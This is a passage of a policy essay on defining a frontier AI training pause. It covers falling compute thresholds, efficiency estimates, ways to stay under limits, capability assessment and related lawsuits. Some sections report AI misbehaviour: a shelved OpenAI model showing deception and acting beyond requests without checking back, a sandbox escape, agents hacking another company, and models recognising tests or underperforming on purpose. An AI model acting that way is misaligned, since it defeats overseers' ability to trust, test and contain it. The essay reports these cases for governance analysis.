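to go on forbidding the same models. With a threefold gain each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP must drop to 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. With a sixfold gain it must drop to 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22. A government that left the number alone would by then be permitting models that once needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency gain to get effective compute, so a constant limit on training compute is a rising limit on effective compute.

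| Yearly efficiency gain | 10^25 limit after one year | After three years | How often the limit must halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Every 12 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Every 7.6 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | Every 4.6 months |
| 10× | 10^24 | 10^22 | Every 3.6 months |
| 20× | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^21 | Every 2.8 months |

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to compare models that had taken different tests. As Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, explains, the method resembles chess ratings: each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the model's expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

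score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this curve to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models put them all on one scale. The best models gained about 0.6 units a year on that scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The researchers then had to divide that gain between extra compute and better software. As an illustration, if ten times more compute adds 0.42 units and developers use 4.5 times more compute each year, the extra compute accounts for 0.42 × log₁₀ 4.5, or about 0.27 units. Better software accounts for the other 0.33, which would otherwise have taken 10^(0.33/0.42), or about six times, as much compute. This estimate is very sensitive to how much ten times more compute is assumed to add. If it added 0.3 units, a year of better software would be equivalent to 22 times as much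 compute, and if it added 0.6 units, only about twice as much.

The published estimates vary about as widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a range of 2× to 50× for the sixfold figure, depending on the family of models, and two other methods in the same paper gave 10× and 20×. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, which gave a range of 1.5× to 64×. Many such estimates assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than one of these estimates, or substantially faster. None of the estimates fully captures gains in post-training. The best guess in the Epoch AI paper, with post-training included, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

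Some higher estimates measure how quickly later developers catch up with an existing capability. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit, tracked the least compute anyone had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. That minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year. Scher's overall guess was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

This method often relies on a handful of models for each level, and it can produce absurd results. At one level it gave a rate of about 30,000× a year. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took around five times less training compute. Compounded monthly, that is 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. A median is fairly safe from such outliers, but it can't correct for developers who tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also tend to use more compute when answering,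 so some of the apparent reduction in training compute has only shifted to that stage.

The rate a drafter needs depends on the purpose of the pause. The catch-up rate matters if the aim is to stop more developers from matching today's best models, because newcomers can learn from published methods and from the outputs of existing models. If the pause is instead meant to stop anyone from surpassing those models, copying is much less help to the developers it targets. Distillation makes a known level of capability cheaper to reach, but it doesn't by itself give developers a way to exceed the teacher model.

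OpenAI's loss data from November 2026 suggest that the rate may also change abruptly. In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

That doesn't mean efficiency is improving seven times faster, because a developer can also lower a model's loss by using more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with computing power it had not yet been able to use. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation. Capability indices show no similar break, which gives it some support. But it wouldn't much reassure a regulator who had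 set a schedule of cuts from the 2022–2025 trend. They would have watched the loss barely move for years and then seen the accumulated improvement arrive within months.

### How much a pause would slow the gains

All of these rates come from a period when companies were building larger and larger models. Some of the gains depend on that growth, which a pause would change.

Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach the same loss, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the Transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream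 of inventions came from a few whose benefits grew with the size of the runs. A limit that kept runs at a constant size would end that source of progress. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a smaller effect. He asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve one another without more computing power, which resembles progress under a compute limit. He accepts that some methods pay off only in large runs, but guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Run sizes change little in that time, so the measured rates would include little of this effect. He wants companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

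Better data may be a more durable source of gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate is slower than nearly all the other central estimates, but the study covers only public methods, small models and pretraining.

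Researchers can clean and select data without ever training a very large model, so a limit on the size of runs would do little to stop them. But Patel and Han warn that careful selection may help large models less than small ones, and that companies may run short of new text unless synthetic data can replace it. They also say that better recipes saved compute and that many of them made very large runs possible. Work of that kind would be much less useful under a pause.

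Researchers would also be unable to test ideas at full size, and many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. However, Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for about a year with little growth in training compute. A limit would also move talent and money towards efficiency, and Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar worry about a limit on pretraining.

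A limit on the size of runs would therefore probably slow efficiency gains without stopping them, though nobody has measured by how much. Even if it halved the pace, so that a sixfold improvement took two years instead of one, a 10^25 limit would still have to fall to about 6.8 × 10^23 after three years. Adding a cap on research compute would slow the gains further, so the limit could fall more slowly.

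### Compute as a cost that companies cut

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks choosing a different number would not fix the problem. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compares compute thresholds with US banking law, which regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. That law creates bad incentives too, but banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to pass the threshold anyway. AI companies already try to use less compute because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

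In 2024, Ball gave several recent examples. The company Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many weights. Chinese companies and university researchers, who had little compute, had been working especially hard on efficiency. Sakana AI had merged existing open models into a better one with hardly any further training.

He concluded that regulators face a dilemma. If they raise the threshold to follow the frontier, it applies only to the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities without crossing it. If they leave it unchanged, falling chip prices bring much of the industry above it.

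This problem is harder for a pause, because its limit has to fall. At the H100 price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million in computing. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the limit that forbids the same models would be 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $58,000. A rule that at first restricted a few dozen rich companies would then restrict university departments and small firms. It would also be much harder to enforce, because the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility could finish a run of that size in about 12 weeks. At some point, officials have to choose between a limit that permits dangerous models and one that inspectors can't check.

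Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, answers critics of this kind. It recommends using thresholds to decide which models to test. Without them, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on obviously harmless models. Other triggers, such as the number of users, track capability less closely, and many can't be measured until people are already using the model. If reasoning models make pretraining compute less informative, officials can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even for answering questions. They could also cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, though the article admits this is somewhat makeshift.

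The reply is convincing about filters, but it doesn't defend a ban. The article says it would be foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may deploy a model, and it leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. It also expresses doubt that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret run and lie to the government about it. That seems right for secret runs, but most of the avoidance that could undermine a pause needs no secrecy, because a developer could train openly and argue that the text allows it.

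### Planning around the limit

The simplest way to avoid an input limit is to divide the work. A developer can stop a run just below the limit, call the result a finished model, and later resume training under a new name. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, two stages of 6 × 10^24 would each be allowed, though they add up to 1.2 × 10^25. A developer could also train several smaller models and combine them, or have dozens of them work on a task together.

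If the limit counts only pretraining, the developer can shift effort to post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that when governments first proposed compute thresholds, people expected pretraining to use about 99% of a model's training compute. By the time of their paper, observers put post-training's share at 10–20% and expected it to grow.

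The developer can also build on another model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. A developer repeating this result with a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for the student. The teacher might belong to the same company, a competitor, or a developer in a country that never joined the pause.

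Lawmakers typically deal with divided work by adding the parts together. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a bank that knows several deposits in one day are for the same person must treat them as one. A pause could likewise count all the computing used to pretrain and post-train a model, to train any earlier model whose weights it started from, and to produce its synthetic data.

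Ball and Ramakrishnan show that such a count quickly becomes complicated. Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so officials must decide whether to count the wasted operations. A model that keeps learning while people use it blurs the line between training and use. They also imagine a covered model that does much of the work of discovering a new architecture, which the company then uses to train a second model using little compute. Someone would have to decide whether the first model's compute counts toward the second model's total, and whether it matters that people helped with the discovery.

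Distillation causes the same problem. If officials add all of the teacher's training compute to the student's, a small model exceeds the limit even if its training data includes only a few pages of text from a frontier model. If they count the teacher's compute only when it supplied more than a set share of the training data, such as 10%, developers will keep the share just below that.

Since no list can cover every such arrangement, legislatures often add a general clause against avoidance. US law makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to evade the reporting duty, even if each deposit would be lawful on its own. In tax law, US courts can disregard a transaction that has no meaningful economic effect or substantial purpose apart from the tax it saves. Britain's general anti-abuse rule covers tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. A pause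 could similarly forbid developers to arrange their training with the main purpose of staying below the limit while producing a model that the limit is meant to prevent.

Such a clause is itself a standard, because someone would later have to judge the developer's purpose. A developer with a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a strong teacher model could no longer calculate whether the run was allowed. The clause would also be harder to apply to AI than to cash. A person who deposits $9,000 on each of five days usually has no other reason to do so, but a company that trains a smaller model from a larger one saves money whether or not a limit exists. If Ball is right that companies always try to cut compute, nearly every method of avoidance has an honest business explanation. A test of purpose would then miss much of the avoidance, and drafters might do better to ask what the arrangement produced,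 which requires a judgment about capability.

The rule stays mostly clear even with this clause. A start-up that trains far below the limit and uses no stronger model's outputs complies, and the rule could state this explicitly. Developers closer to the limit could ask for a ruling before they train, as taxpayers can ask a tax authority about a planned transaction. Judgment would then be needed only in a few cases near the limit.

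### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these puzzles by attaching duties to companies. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They call the figure illustrative. Under a spending test, regulators don't have to distinguish a new model from an altered old one, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their methods. The test also covers dangers that any test of a single model would miss, such as a company that guards a powerful algorithm carelessly.

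A company might split itself into several firms that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. They can look behind a company to its owners, treat firms under common control as one bank, or treat a group of firms as a single employer. Only five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, so an attempt would be easy to notice.

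This proposal specifies which companies a pause would cover, but not which activities they must stop. It was designed for duties such as disclosure and risk management, which can apply to everything a company does, whereas a ban that broad would close the company's AI business. The spending test would fit well with a cap on the share of compute that goes to research, since that cap already applies to whole companies.

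The approach also tracks risk less well over time, because a billion dollars buys more capability every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for that case, and neither does anyone who proposes to keep lowering a compute limit.

### Earlier limits that stopped working

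The United States has already tried to regulate computing with a number. From 1991 it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (195 MTOPS). *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, follows what happened next:

| Year | Export limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
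| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling each year, as ordinary computers made abroad became faster. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link many permitted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. From then on, no limit could work, because anyone could assemble a forbidden machine from permitted ones. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

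In one respect, the comparison makes a training limit look better than it should. The export limit mostly failed by catching harmless machines, and officials could ease that problem by raising the limit, which exporters welcomed. When a training limit fails, it lets dangerous models through, and officials must tighten it against the wishes of the companies it binds. But the rules on clusters had a gap that a training limit can close, because it can count operations across all the chips in a run, even when they are spread across many machines.

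LawAI's article describes other laws whose wording no longer matched their purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically "in orbit". The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979, even though they were the treaty's only two leading parties and both understood the problem.

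The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became obsolete in less than six years, without anyone planning it. Congress expected digital tape to become the usual way to copy music at home, wrote detailed rules for it, and excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't cover the device, even though it recognized that this would gut the law. A compute limit that counts only pretraining would repeat this mistake, because it would depend on developers continuing to build models as they did when it was drafted.

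LawAI considers some compute-based measure almost certainly necessary for regulating frontier models, but expects any threshold to become over-inclusive and under-inclusive soon after it takes effect, as compute gets cheaper and smaller runs produce stronger models. It recommends stating the rule's purpose in the text, regularly reviewing whether the threshold still serves that purpose, and letting an agency change the threshold quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

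### Ways of updating the number

The repairs on offer differ mainly in how much judgment they bring back into a rule that was supposed to do without it.

| Repair | What someone must still judge after signing | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cuts | Nothing about the number | Progress doesn't match the forecast |
| Index | Which models, tests and compute estimates to use | The data are poor, or companies influence them |
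| Agency updates | When to change the number, and by how much | Delay and lobbying |

An agreement can schedule cuts in advance, for example by dividing the limit by six every year. Everyone can then plan ahead, and no official can change the limit to favour a company. But errors compound. If the drafters assume a threefold yearly gain and the real one is sixfold, the limit is eight times too high after three years. If they make the opposite mistake, it is eight times too low and stops a lot of harmless work. Estimates of the yearly gain run from 2× to 50×, so a long schedule is mostly a guess.

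An index ties the limit to measured efficiency. If the least compute needed to reach a fixed score falls by half, so does the limit. Ho and colleagues' method could supply the measurements, and in simulated data it reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. However, different methods in their paper gave efficiency gains of 6×, 10× and 20× a year, so the choice of formula could change next year's limit more than threefold. Negotiators can fix the formula in advance, but companies may not publish their training compute unless the agreement requires it. Companies that wanted a looser limit could also hold back their efficient methods or depress their test scores.

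An agency could reduce that dependence by training small reference models itself every year, using the best methods it knows of, and recording how much compute they need to match last year's models. Patel and Han's experiment nearly tested this idea. At the H100 price used earlier, each of their largest runs would cost about $12.50, so expense is no obstacle. The agency would still miss secret methods and any gains that appear only in large runs.

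Letting an agency set the number brings back the most discretion, and it is the only one of these repairs that can respond to unexpected developments. US agencies normally have to invite public comments and then wait 30 days before a new regulation takes effect, but they can move faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the department announced a rule against the modified chips and waived the waiting period, so the rule took effect in less than a week. By then, Nvidia had been able to sell the modified chips for much of a year.

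An agency that updates a limit has much less power than an assessor who applies a capability standard. The agency makes one public decision that applies to everyone, so it can't easily use that decision to punish a single company. A statute can restrict the agency further, for instance by allowing it only to lower the limit, and by no more than a factor of ten a year.

How a treaty updates its input limit also determines who benefits when the parties can't agree. If the number stays fixed until every party consents to a change, the limit becomes looser by default, and a country that wants it loose only has to stall. If the treaty instead schedules cuts that take effect unless the parties vote to suspend them, that country has to persuade the others to suspend them.

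## Whether capability can be judged reliably and fairly

A ban on dangerously capable models covers the same models however little compute they took to train, so it doesn't weaken as training gets cheaper. Critics object that assessors' findings come late and are open to dispute. An assessor learns what a model can do only after the developer has done at least part of the training, and by then the developer has a lot of money at stake and good reason to contest the result.

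### Testing a model before it is finished

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An assessor can test these copies and stop the run if one comes too close to the threshold. Frequent tests limit how far a model can overshoot. If the assessor tests a copy each time training compute has grown by half, a run that goes from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP needs 12 tests (1.5^12 ≈ 130).

A copy from the middle of pretraining will look weaker than the finished model, though, because it has had no post-training. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 22 points apart on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The assessor would have to give each copy a shortened round of post-training before testing it, and might still underestimate how capable the developer could later make it.

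In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had also recently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It released GPT-6 Astra in September. A finding about capability may therefore affect training if it comes early enough, although the hacking incident probably mattered at least as much here.

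The review of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, came too late to affect its training. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to work much better without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up a valuable product over a safety judgement, which is some evidence that such reviews can influence a developer's decisions. But under a training pause, the developer would already have broken the law by the time the assessor reached this verdict. Cancelling a release also leaves the model's weights in existence, so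 staff can still use them and thieves can still copy them.

OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models a few days earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the stop to the sandbox escape of 20 September rather than to the review. OpenAI decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming the one that had produced the escaped model. The review, which covered a finished model, halted only a release. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next version.

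Jain described faults in the model's behavior, not its capability, so even a perfect forecast of its abilities would not have revealed them.

### Forecasting ability from a training plan

An assessor who wants to rule before training starts has to predict how capable the model will be. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of doing this for the best models of the day. The simplest fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's training compute or release date directly into a benchmark score. The others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score. One measure was an Elo rating, as in chess, based on people's choices between two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

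The researchers tried the methods on 38 existing models and six benchmarks. They ordered the models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points. This measure is roughly the size of a typical miss, with large misses counting extra.

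| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used the release date, which would be a problem during a pause. The date gives no information about a particular training run. It probably predicts well because it reflects everything the industry has learned and spent up to that point, and a pause would interrupt that trend. An assessor reviewing a training plan would know the compute, but the best method based on compute missed by 10.5 points.

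An error of that size forces the assessor to leave a wide margin. Suppose a pause forbids any model that would score above 70% on a test of dangerous skills, and the forecasting errors follow a bell curve. A run with a forecast of 60% then has about a 17% chance of breaking the limit. To keep the chance below 1%, the assessor would have to refuse every run with a forecast above

70 − 2.33 × 10.5 ≈ 46%

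Many of the refused models would have finished well below 70%. A capability standard that must be applied before training therefore blocks a lot of harmless training, and its supporters criticize compute limits for the same fault.

Forecasts of when models will reach a given level are even vaguer. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Their shorter-term forecasts look more accurate. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, at the start of 2026, and Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

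The study probably overstates some difficulties and understates others. It used only public information, whereas an assessor inside a company could also study the training data and the results of smaller runs. On the other hand, some of its test periods lasted only two months, there were few frontier models to learn from, and its methods ignored the extra computing that newer models use while answering.

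### What a capability index can establish

Once there is a model to test, those enforcing a pause could compare its score on a capability index with a fixed ceiling. Ho and colleagues fitted all their models and benchmarks at once, so they can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' results link the benchmarks.

Chance is one source of error in such a score. If a model answers a fraction p of a benchmark's N questions correctly, the standard error of its estimated capability is about

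1 / (slope × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

If a model scores 50% on a benchmark with 500 questions and a slope of 1, the estimate of its capability has a standard error of 0.09 units. The error rises to 0.21 at a score of 95% and 0.45 at 99%. The best models have gained about 0.6 units a year, so an error of 0.45 equals about nine months of progress, while an error of 0.09 equals less than two. Benchmarks are therefore least informative about models that answer nearly every question correctly, which are the models a pause is most concerned with. Using ten equally informative benchmarks would reduce the error by a factor of about three, but people would have to keep writing harder ones.

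Adding more questions doesn't help if the testers elicit too little of the model's ability on all of them. When Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. With a slope of 1, the gap is 1.2 units, or two years of frontier progress. The better system may lead partly because it has features designed for that benchmark. Even so, an agreement that sets a ceiling on an index score would have to specify how hard the testers must try, because otherwise a company could stay below the ceiling by testing its models badly.

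Another objection is that the scale ranks models without measuring the distances between them. The S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability is an assumption. Similar curves can fit the data about as well, but they stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The Mohs scale of hardness has the same limitation. It puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the step from corundum to diamond is much larger than the one from topaz to corundum.

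How much this matters depends on how the pause uses the index. A fixed ceiling, such as "nothing more capable than today's best model", only requires the index to rank models in the right order, so the objection has little effect on it. The objection is much more serious for a rule that lets companies advance by five points a year, because nobody can show that five points near the top of the scale represent the same increase in ability, or in danger, as five points lower down. Estimates of whether AI progress is speeding up have the same weakness.

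Even the order in which the method ranks models can mislead. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number oversimplifies what models can do, and that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks. A model could score below the ceiling overall and still be the best in the world at designing viruses. The method also estimates all the scores together, so new data can shift an old model's score and could put a company in breach when it has changed nothing. Negotiators could prevent this by freezing the set of benchmarks, but then the tests would become too easy for newer models and developers would learn what was in them.

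### Models and companies that perform for the test

Models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. Developers may also test too little, because finding a dangerous ability could force them to stop training.

The AI Futures Project thinks the fine-tuning check described earlier would probably expose deliberate underperformance. For a pause, it hardly matters whether the auditors uncovered a skill or, as a company might argue, taught it to the model. If a few hours of fine-tuning produce a model that can help build a weapon, anyone who steals the weights can do the same fine-tuning.

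The project also suggests that some benchmarks be private and that companies disclose whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are. AI systems could do part of the auditing, and the auditor could then shut them down and wipe their memory to protect trade secrets. These methods seem promising for finding hidden abilities. Hidden behaviour is harder to find, because fine-tuning can bring out a skill but can't easily show whether a model that was honest during the test will also be honest in situations that appear unmonitored.

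### Pressure on the assessor

Even with good tests, assessors have to make a judgement, and the people affected will try to influence it. The AI Futures Project worries about companies pressing assessors for favourable findings and about governments using assessors to punish companies they dislike. Nobody can prove that a judgement call was biased. Excusing a breach of a compute limit is easier to expose, because the official has to ignore a logged figure that a whistleblower can copy and a journalist can understand.

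Relations between the US government and the AI companies make the second danger easy to imagine. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as both a bogeyman for President Trump's supporters and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. If assessors appointed by that government refused Anthropic a training run, it would be hard for the company to tell whether they had acted honestly, and for the government to show that they had. Statistics would not settle the question either, because about five frontier companies with a few reviews each a year would produce too few decisions for two refusals in a row to prove anything.

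Officials can also abuse a fixed limit, by auditing one company's logs more often than another's or by setting the number just above what a favoured company plans to use. But a company accused of breaking the limit can produce its records and show that it didn't, while a company accused of having a dangerous model can offer only more arguments about what the evidence means.

Assessments may also be less reliable if companies choose and pay their own assessors. The AI Futures Project mentions that governments could certify private assessors, as they approve the bodies that accredit colleges or inspect ships. Shipowners generally choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives inspectors a reason not to be stricter than their competitors. Banks had a similar arrangement with the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities generously before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator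 could avoid most of this conflict of interest by assigning assessors to companies and paying the assessors from a levy on the whole industry. The project recommends vetting and assigning auditors in advance. It also expects that the United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors than the US government would to choose them alone.

Current US policy relies on companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

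- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

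The accord improves on a pure release test by covering training as well as deployment. But its outside auditor has a narrower job than the assessor in a pause. The auditor examines whether a company's controls work, and nobody is assigned to decide whether a planned model is too dangerous to train. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start".

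Internal checks also depend on whether executives listen. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's third and fourth layers might help if the auditor and the board committee hear about such warnings and can act on them.

### Fair notice and the Public Citizen lawsuit

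People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held, in *Connally v. General Construction Co.*, that a criminal law is void if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. Later decisions added that vague laws let officials enforce them arbitrarily, and the AI Futures Project has the same worry about assessors. American courts are more lenient towards vague rules for business, partly because companies can get advice and often ask a regulator to clarify. A ban on dangerously capable models would therefore have a better chance in court if it relied on fines, at least at first, and let developers get a ruling in advance.

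Even a precisely worded ban, such as "no model above 150 on this index", leaves a developer unable to tell whether a planned training run is lawful, because nobody knows before training what the model will score. Lawmakers can make such a ban fair by punishing only developers who continue after a test shows that the model exceeds the limit. Developers then always have notice, but they get it only after the model that the ban was meant to prevent exists.

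A lawsuit from November 2026 raises the same questions about a court order. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and quotes the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint also calls the companies' practices a public nuisance.

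Accounts of what the nonprofits want differ in ways that would matter greatly to an engineer. Claims Journal describes an order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes one barring the development or deployment of new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Two concern development: recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

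Claims Journal also reports on requests from two other sets of plaintiffs. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. The table shows what each wording would leave open.

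| Possible order | What the company would have to guess |
|---|---|
| No further development of existing products | Whether it may fix a security flaw |
| No new models | Whether an updated version of an old model is new |
| No artificial general intelligence | Which tests count, and how the model will do on them |
| No recursive self-improvement | How much help from AI its researchers may use |
| No new models without outside oversight | Who qualifies as an overseer, and how much power they need |
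| No self-improving models unless they share human values | What evidence would be enough |

A court order usually has to be more specific than a statute, because it tells named parties what to do and they can be jailed or fined for contempt if they disobey. Federal judges must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail in the order itself. California's courts also require clarity, though they tolerate some loose words. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the state's Supreme Court upheld a public-nuisance order that forbade gang members, among other things, to annoy or harass residents who had complained about them. The judges thought the context made the meaning clear enough. Most people roughly know what it means to harass a neighbour, but "artificial general intelligence" has no comparable everyday meaning. The complaint describes it as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence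 "in most or all cognitive domains". Those are very different thresholds, since a model could match humans in most domains years before it matches them in all.

Florida's request is the easiest to turn into a clear order, because a company can find out before training whether it has an approved overseer. The overseer would still need a basis for saying yes or no, so the overseer would have to resolve the vagueness instead of the court, but could do so before the run begins. The eight states' condition could amount to a complete ban on self-improving models, because no company could satisfy it if the nonprofits are right that nobody can reliably control these systems.

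Florida's motion also applies to only one company. OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards, but that policies should cover the whole industry. The remark is self-serving, but an order against one company does send its customers to competitors who may be no safer. The nonprofits partly avoid this problem by suing five developers at once. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in their case, and Florida's motion was still pending.

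### A dispute over 150 kilotons

Fixed limits also cause disputes, even when nobody doubts what they forbid. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, although both said they would respect the limit from 1976. For much of the 1980s, each accused the other of breaking it.

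They disagreed about measurement. Outsiders could not observe an explosion's yield, only the seismic waves that reached their instruments. Seismologists convert one into the other with a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

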